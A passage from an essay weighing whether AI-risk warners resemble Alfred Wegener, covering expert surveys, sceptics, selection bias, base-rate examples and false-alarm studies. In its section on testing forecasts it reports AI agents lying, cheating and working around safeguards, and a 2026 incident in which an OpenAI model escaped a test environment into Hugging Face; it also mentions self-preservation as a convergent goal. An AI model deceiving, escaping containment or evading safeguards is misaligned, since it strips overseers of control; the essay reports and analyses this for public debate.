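Field also found that 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Many geologists similarly did not know the methods behind the magnetic evidence for drift. But the correlation in Field's survey is weak (−0.23,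 which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation), and the causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The response rate was 10 percent, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

In an older, better-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of its questions, which asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 responses had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 10 percent for one of four versions of the question and 5 percent for the rest.

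The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the survey. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that questions framed this way promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. That is a good reason not to put much trust in the exact figures. Still, respondents who thought the idea absurd could have answered zero, and at least half of all respondents answered 5 percent or more.

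*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed almost 100,000 researchers with published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. Only 9 percent thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. About 3 percent of the answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers for the team, calls this a corrective to media hype.

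The survey results show that extinction was not most researchers' main worry, but not that they rejected the possibility. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might well name misinformation instead, because it is already happening. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6 percent of answers, which does not mean the other researchers think it is impossible. Another 4 percent of answers concerned the alignment and control of AI, which is closely related to existential risk. The results are also old for this field. Tech Brew (2025) points out that the team collected them before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

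Opinion seems to have moved towards concern since then. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. The question was about policy, and a researcher could favour a slowdown because of jobs or fraud rather than catastrophic risk. Even so, it would be odd to say that a field with these views has dismissed the warnings.

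Some of the warnings come from the people building these systems. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a "real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Because people choose whether to sign a statement, the signatures don't show what share of researchers agree. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing AI alignment, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) says that he and the company heads who also called for caution "are not outside critics". Unlike Wegener, who had no training in geology, these people work in the field they are warning about.

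### Concern and near-certainty

Whether people worried about AI are disagreeing with experts depends on what they claim. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which many leading AI scientists signed in 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, and a 5 percent chance would be enough to justify it. Someone who holds this view agrees with many experts, and so doesn't need Wegener as a precedent for rejecting a consensus.

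Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do disagree with most AI experts in claiming that catastrophe is nearly certain, as they do in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the 2023 survey the mean answer was 16.2 percent, so at most 18 percent of respondents can have answered 90 percent or higher (16.2 ÷ 90 = 0.18). The true share was probably much smaller, since this limit assumes that everyone else answered zero.

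*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that experts are divided and says that this does not prove the book's thesis. It interprets the division as a sign that the field is immature. The page argues that immaturity is reassuring in most fields, since physicists who still disagreed about the nature of matter could not have built a nuclear bomb, but that it is not reassuring in AI, where companies can build powerful systems without understanding how they work. The page does not appeal to vindicated contrarians such as Wegener, and its argument is better than such an appeal because it depends on something specific to AI.

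In 2025 the claim that superintelligence is close also went against most expert opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. One very destructive hurricane can cause losses on that scale, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

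### Sceptics as dissenters

Since so many prominent people now warn about AI, people who doubt the warnings can also claim to be challenging an orthodoxy. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable about AI's future. He says Hubinger's 10 percent figure seems "plucked out of thin air". He also objects to treating Hinton's Nobel prize as proof of authority, saying that cognitive scientists despair of Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness.

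In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He says journalists and politicians accept it because they assume the people making the technology must know best. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* goes further and treats the warnings as a business strategy, whereas Ball thinks many of the people giving them are sincere.

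If Ball is right, he is in Wegener's position, and Hubinger and Hinton are in the position of the confident geologists. A believer in AI risk could reply that AI companies profit from building AI and that the people who warn against it are the real dissenters. Since both sides can compare themselves to Wegener, the precedent doesn't help anyone decide between them. The comparison also depends on who counts as an expert. Ball would give more weight to cognitive scientists and linguists, and Field to people who know the literature on AI safety.

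### A past event and a forecast

Wegener made a claim about what had already happened to the Earth, so geologists could search the rocks for further evidence. His claim also implied that the continents might still be moving, and astronomers eventually measured that movement. Claims about AI risk are forecasts about systems that mostly do not exist yet, and their most direct confirmation would be the predicted disaster.

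Researchers can still test parts of the forecast. Cotra notes that people once debated whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run without supervision, and that both have happened. There are also thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. These observations make some steps towards a loss of control more plausible, but they do not show that humans will permanently lose control.

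Evidence of this kind is harder to interpret than the magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which could show whether the floor was spreading or fixed. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames poor security at OpenAI, where engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. An international scientific panel, which *Who Can Say No?* cites with approval, concluded that stopping this incident offers no assurance that humans can control more capable systems. Both could be right, and nobody has found a measurement comparable to the stripes on which people who fear extinction from AI and people who dismiss that risk would make clearly different predictions.

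People can also change whether a forecast about AI comes true. The continents moved regardless of what geologists thought, but a warning about AI might lead companies and governments to prevent the disaster. Sceptics could then say there had never been any danger, and it would be difficult to prove them wrong. A person who was right about AI risk might therefore never be vindicated as Wegener was.

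Mistakes also differ in their consequences. Geologists who wrongly rejected drift held back their science for some decades, but they could correct the error once better evidence arrived. Nobody could correct a mistake that led to extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction or something similar is 5 percent, the median answer in 2023, and a safety measure would cut it by a tenth, to 4.5 percent. That would remove a 1 in 200 chance of an irreversible disaster, which would justify considerable expense. Unnecessary restrictions also do harm, such as delaying useful medicines, so the same reasoning supports a precaution with small downsides much more clearly than a permanent ban.

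## The selection-bias objection and the replies to it

Selection bias is the most serious problem with citing Wegener as a precedent, for AI risk or anything else. It is the error of drawing a general lesson from cases chosen because of how they turned out. People remember Wegener because he was right. To learn how often rejected ideas are right, one would also have to count the wrong ones, which hardly anyone remembers.

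### Who else cites Wegener

Trefil writes that when he explains science to the public, people complain that scientists are closed-minded. They bring up Galileo or Wegener, then compare these men's treatment with their own trouble getting scientists to listen to theories about ESP or UFOs. In the North Coast Journal, the columnist Barry Evans lists other ideas that people have defended by citing Wegener: that vaccines cause autism, that an odd asteroid proves intelligent aliens exist, and that Noah's flood happened. On its own, the precedent supports each of these ideas just as strongly as it supports a claim about AI.

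Scientists sometimes reason the same way in journals. *The puzzle of scientific progress* (2026) cites Wegener, along with John Snow's discovery that cholera spreads through water, to show that resistance to disruptive ideas is a recurring pattern. *Complement proteins in unexpected places* asserts that most great biomedical discoveries were rejected at first. Its examples include Barry Marshall, who drank a broth of bacteria to prove that they cause stomach ulcers.

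Even if that assertion is true, it concerns the share of great discoveries that experts first rejected. Someone judging a new idea needs to know the share of rejected ideas that later prove to be great discoveries, which could be tiny even if experts first rejected every great discovery.

Experts don't resist every surprising discovery. In *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*, Shechtman (2013) compares his own discovery with two others from the mid-1980s that also won Nobel Prizes. His took a long time to gain acceptance, but he says there was no controversy about one of the others, fullerenes, which are ball-shaped carbon molecules. Lists of resisted discoveries leave out cases like fullerenes.

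### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 radical hypotheses, of which 20 are true. Experts reject half of the true ones and 95 percent of the false ones. They therefore reject 10 true hypotheses and 931 false ones, and the chance that a rejected hypothesis is true is

10 ÷ (10 + 931) ≈ 1.1%

A hypothesis has a 2 percent chance of being true before the experts judge it, so their rejection nearly halves that chance. Of the 59 hypotheses they do not reject, 10, or about 17 percent, are true.

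Now suppose someone finds independent evidence for one of the rejected hypotheses, and this evidence is 20 times more likely to turn up if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds rise from 10 to 931 to 200 to 931, a probability of about 18 percent, which makes the hypothesis about as credible as one the experts had not rejected.

These results depend on how well the experts tell true hypotheses from false ones. In the table below, they always reject 95 percent of the false hypotheses, and only the share of true ones they reject varies.

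| Share of true hypotheses that experts reject | Chance that a rejected hypothesis is true | Chance after the new evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.2% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 28% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 29% |
| 100% | 2.1% | 30% |

If experts reject true and false ideas equally often, their rejection isn't evidence either way, and the chance that a rejected idea is true stays at 2 percent. Even if they reject every true idea, that chance rises only to 2.1 percent. So showing that the experts judge badly can remove a reason to doubt an idea, but it gives almost no reason to believe it.

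The result also depends on how many of the hypotheses are assumed to be true. If 100 of the 1,000 were true, a rejected one would have a 5.5 percent chance of being true, and the new evidence would raise that to 54 percent.

The evidence also has to be independent of the experts' verdict. If they had already considered it when they rejected the idea, counting it again at full strength would overstate the probability that the idea is right. Much of Wegener's evidence had this weakness, because geologists already knew about the shared fossils and explained them with sunken land bridges. The magnetic stripes on the sea floor were new evidence that geologists had not considered when they rejected drift.

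### Counts of neglected papers

Nobody appears to have made the count that the example requires, which would trace what became of every radical hypothesis proposed in some period, including the forgotten ones.

The closest research concerns "sleeping beauties", papers that are hardly cited for years and then cited heavily. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports his earlier finding that the chance of a deeply neglected paper "awakening" falls rapidly with the length of the neglect. The chance follows a power law, so it drops by the same factor each time the period of neglect doubles. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) adds that current citation models can't predict which papers will awaken. It also finds that the most extreme cases often become important in a different discipline from their original one.

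This research suggests that long-neglected work seldom recovers, but work can be rejected without being neglected. Geologists discussed Wegener's book at length, and a citation count would have included the attacks on it. Citations don't measure truth either, since a correct paper can go largely uncited because it is dull.

Any count of contrarians also depends on when someone makes it. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* argues that contrarian views spread because they are provocative, whether or not they are true. One reader replied that there is an opposite effect, since a contrarian who is articulate and correct persuades people and the view stops being contrarian. A survey of today's contrarian views would leave out continental drift because geologists now accept it.

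### Counts of false alarms

Warnings of danger resemble the AI case more closely than theories about the Earth's crust do. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, and other dangers that people warned of early. The agency's editors were looking for ignored warnings, so someone who read only these cases would conclude that warnings are usually right. All the case studies in the first volume, from 2001, were of ignored warnings. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable.

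To fill the gap, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the danger was not real. Four cases passed:

- the warning labels that the United States required on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
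- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- American restrictions on irradiating food to kill germs
- extra planting of maize in 1971, in case a crop disease returned

They judged the danger real in about a third of the 88 cases and considered the evidence still unsettled in another third.

Four out of 88 is less than 5 percent, but this is not the share of all warnings that prove false, because the list began with cases that critics of regulation had complained about. It therefore leaves out most warnings that everyone accepted and most that everyone ignored. The definition is also narrow enough to exclude the supposed link between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism, one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades, because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

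Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a paper in a risk journal. Cox (2007) objected sharply in the same journal, arguing in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria could label even nonexistent risks as real. He said they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their review is good evidence that critics often call a warning false before anyone knows whether it is, but it can't supply a base rate.

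### Lists of failed predictions

The political scientist John Mueller collects examples on the other side in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). His examples include a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, H. G. Wells, who thought the end of "everything we call life" was close, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear war. Mueller sees the fear of AI as the latest in this series. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a similar list, which includes overpopulation, pollution and global warming.

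Mueller's list is also selective, because he chose predictions that failed. Clarke and Eddy's *Warnings* opens with predictions that came true, and neither collection can show how often warnings are right. A list of one person's forecasts can be selective too. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, and its author acknowledges deliberately choosing poor forecasts.

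Lists of failed apocalypses are also weaker evidence than they look, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to list it. Some of the listed predictions have not clearly failed, either. Nuclear war and severe global warming could still happen, and the "next war" that the prime minister feared killed tens of millions of people. Mueller also quotes with approval a newspaper's remark that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If such restraint is why there has been no nuclear war, the warnings may have helped to prevent it.

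Still, the list is a fair reason to distrust people who are nearly certain of disaster, as Morgenthau was, but it has much less bearing on a forecast of 10 percent. Mueller complains that if humanity survives the next decade, people who gave that figure will be able to say they were 90 percent right. He is correct that survival would not refute them. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and another at 1 percent, survival is only 1.1 times as likely on the second forecast as on the first (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so it should hardly change anyone's mind about which forecast was better.

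Such forecasters can be tested only on many predictions. If someone gave 30 unrelated disasters a 10 percent chance each, and those odds were right, about three should happen. The chance of none happening would be about 4 percent, so if none did, the forecaster was probably too alarmed.

### What a single case can refute

One reply to the selection-bias objection is that a single case, however it was found, is enough to refute the claim that experts are never wrong. This is true, but hardly anyone believes that claim. Trefil, for example, accepts that geologists had the wrong picture of the Earth, but he notes that they gave up the beliefs of a lifetime within five years once the data came in. He concludes that scientists reject ESP and UFOs because the data are missing, not because their minds are closed.

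The reply succeeds against anyone who argues that a claim must be false because experts reject it. In the invented example, 10 of the 941 rejected hypotheses are true. The selection-bias objection is a reason to start with a low probability that a contrarian is right, but it does not show that any particular contrarian is wrong. Pointing out that most prophets of doom have been mistaken therefore does not identify an error in Yudkowsky's argument.

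### Small chances of extreme harm

A stronger reply is that a warning may deserve action even if it is probably wrong. Suppose each of the 941 rejected hypotheses was a warning of a different disaster that a precaution would reliably prevent. Acting on all of them would mean taking 941 precautions to prevent 10 disasters, or about 94 per disaster. That is worthwhile if a disaster would do more than about 94 times as much harm as a precaution, and human extinction would far exceed that ratio for most safety measures.

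But this reasoning would justify acting on almost any warning, however implausible, if the predicted disaster were big enough, and nobody can take precautions against all of them. Evidence makes it much easier to choose. For warnings backed by the independent evidence in the example, it would take about six precautions to prevent one disaster. Wegener's story provides no such evidence about AI.

The swine flu case is an example. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. They had a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million to produce the vaccine. About 40 million people were vaccinated before it became clear that no epidemic was coming, and the campaign led to some deaths.

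The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had prevented all of the harm from another such pandemic, the money would have been well spent at any probability above

$135 million ÷ $3,900 million ≈ 3.5%

The calculation leaves out the deaths the campaign caused. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this, though some members reportedly considered it during a break and thought distribution would take too long. A small chance of catastrophe was a good reason to make the vaccine, but whether it also justified injecting everyone at once depended on how quickly the vaccine could reach people.

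The government's own health experts warned about swine flu, so the case supports taking precautions but not trusting contrarians. Much of the concern about AI also doesn't depend on trusting contrarians, since many AI researchers share it.

### Marks of a successful contrarian

If some contrarians are more reliable than others, the base rate for all contrarians is the wrong one to use. In 2009, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an outsider can pick out the reliable ones.

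In *Contrarian Excuses*, which he wrote after an argument with Yudkowsky, Hanson says that contrarian views are less accurate on average than standard ones. Outsiders should therefore give most of them a lower probability, though perhaps one high enough to justify further investigation. A contrarian who wants more credence than that should point to "strong outside indicators", features that correlate with being right. Saying that people laughed at Galileo too is not enough, and neither is saying that the experts are biased, because contrarians have at least as many biases.

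Hanson also rejects the excuse that few people who have studied a contrarian view closely disagree with it. Critics lose patience sooner than supporters, so the people who study a view longest are mostly those who like it. Field's suggestion that sceptics about AI risk are often just unfamiliar with the arguments is open to this objection.

Yudkowsky answered in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* that he was generally pessimistic about finding outside indicators. The best one he could think of was that a field had ignored its own carefully gathered experimental evidence for decades. His example was Gary Taubes, a writer who accused nutrition scientists of this. Yudkowsky said nothing like this about AI, so he had no use for the argument himself. He wrote that "meta should be spice, not meat", and preferred to examine the arguments about AI directly.

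When that is impossible, Yudkowsky suggested polling thousands of educated people on many disputed questions, finding those who correctly answered a few settled ones, and seeing what else they tend to believe. But he counted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as settled, though physicists still argue about it. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event really happens. If it is wrong, the poll would pick out people who share his mistakes.

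The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a better test in *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015). He would score people only where they depart from expert consensus, adding points when they are right and subtracting them when they are wrong. A single success would not be enough, because if 1,000 people each backed a random rejected hypothesis from the invented example, about 11 would be right by luck and each would look like a visionary. Wegener's score would be mixed, since he was right that the continents had moved but wrong about the forces that moved them and most of the dates.

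Hanson later proposed his own mark in *How to be a usually right contrarian*. He advises looking for places where accepted results in two fields conflict, then working out which field is wrong. Wegener's case fits this advice well, since he used the surveyors' findings on isostasy against the palaeontologists' sunken land bridges. However, Hanson's evidence that the method usually works consists mainly of his own ideas, and he admits that contrarian claims usually fail.

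Yudkowsky also thinks success is rare. According to Hanson's *Why Be Contrarian?*, Yudkowsky expects readers of his later book to find at most two chances in a lifetime to improve substantially on what their civilisation knows, each requiring years of work.

### The experts' reasons

The remaining reply is that people can examine the experts' reasons instead of relying on base rates alone. Econlib's *How confident should you be* recommends that anyone who shares an article against mainstream climate science also share one explaining why climatologists reject its argument, and then show why the climatologists are mistaken. A person who can't explain the experts' objection has no basis for siding against them.

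This method would have given mixed results if applied to Wegener around 1930. Jeffreys's objection to the proposed forces was sound, but Willis's argument from the matching coastlines and the appeal to Pratt's model were not.

Examining experts' reasons for rejecting a claim also helps to settle which row of the table applies. If they reject it because they tested it and it failed, they will seldom reject a true claim, and the upper rows are closer to the truth. Their verdict should count for little if they reject claims that threaten their methods or careers, because they will then reject true claims almost as often as false ones. Examining the reasons takes time and some technical knowledge, and an outsider can easily misjudge them. For AI risk, it means asking what sceptics such as Ball and Dietterich object to. Dietterich's objection to the wording of a survey, for example, does not settle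 whether people could control a system more intelligent than they are.
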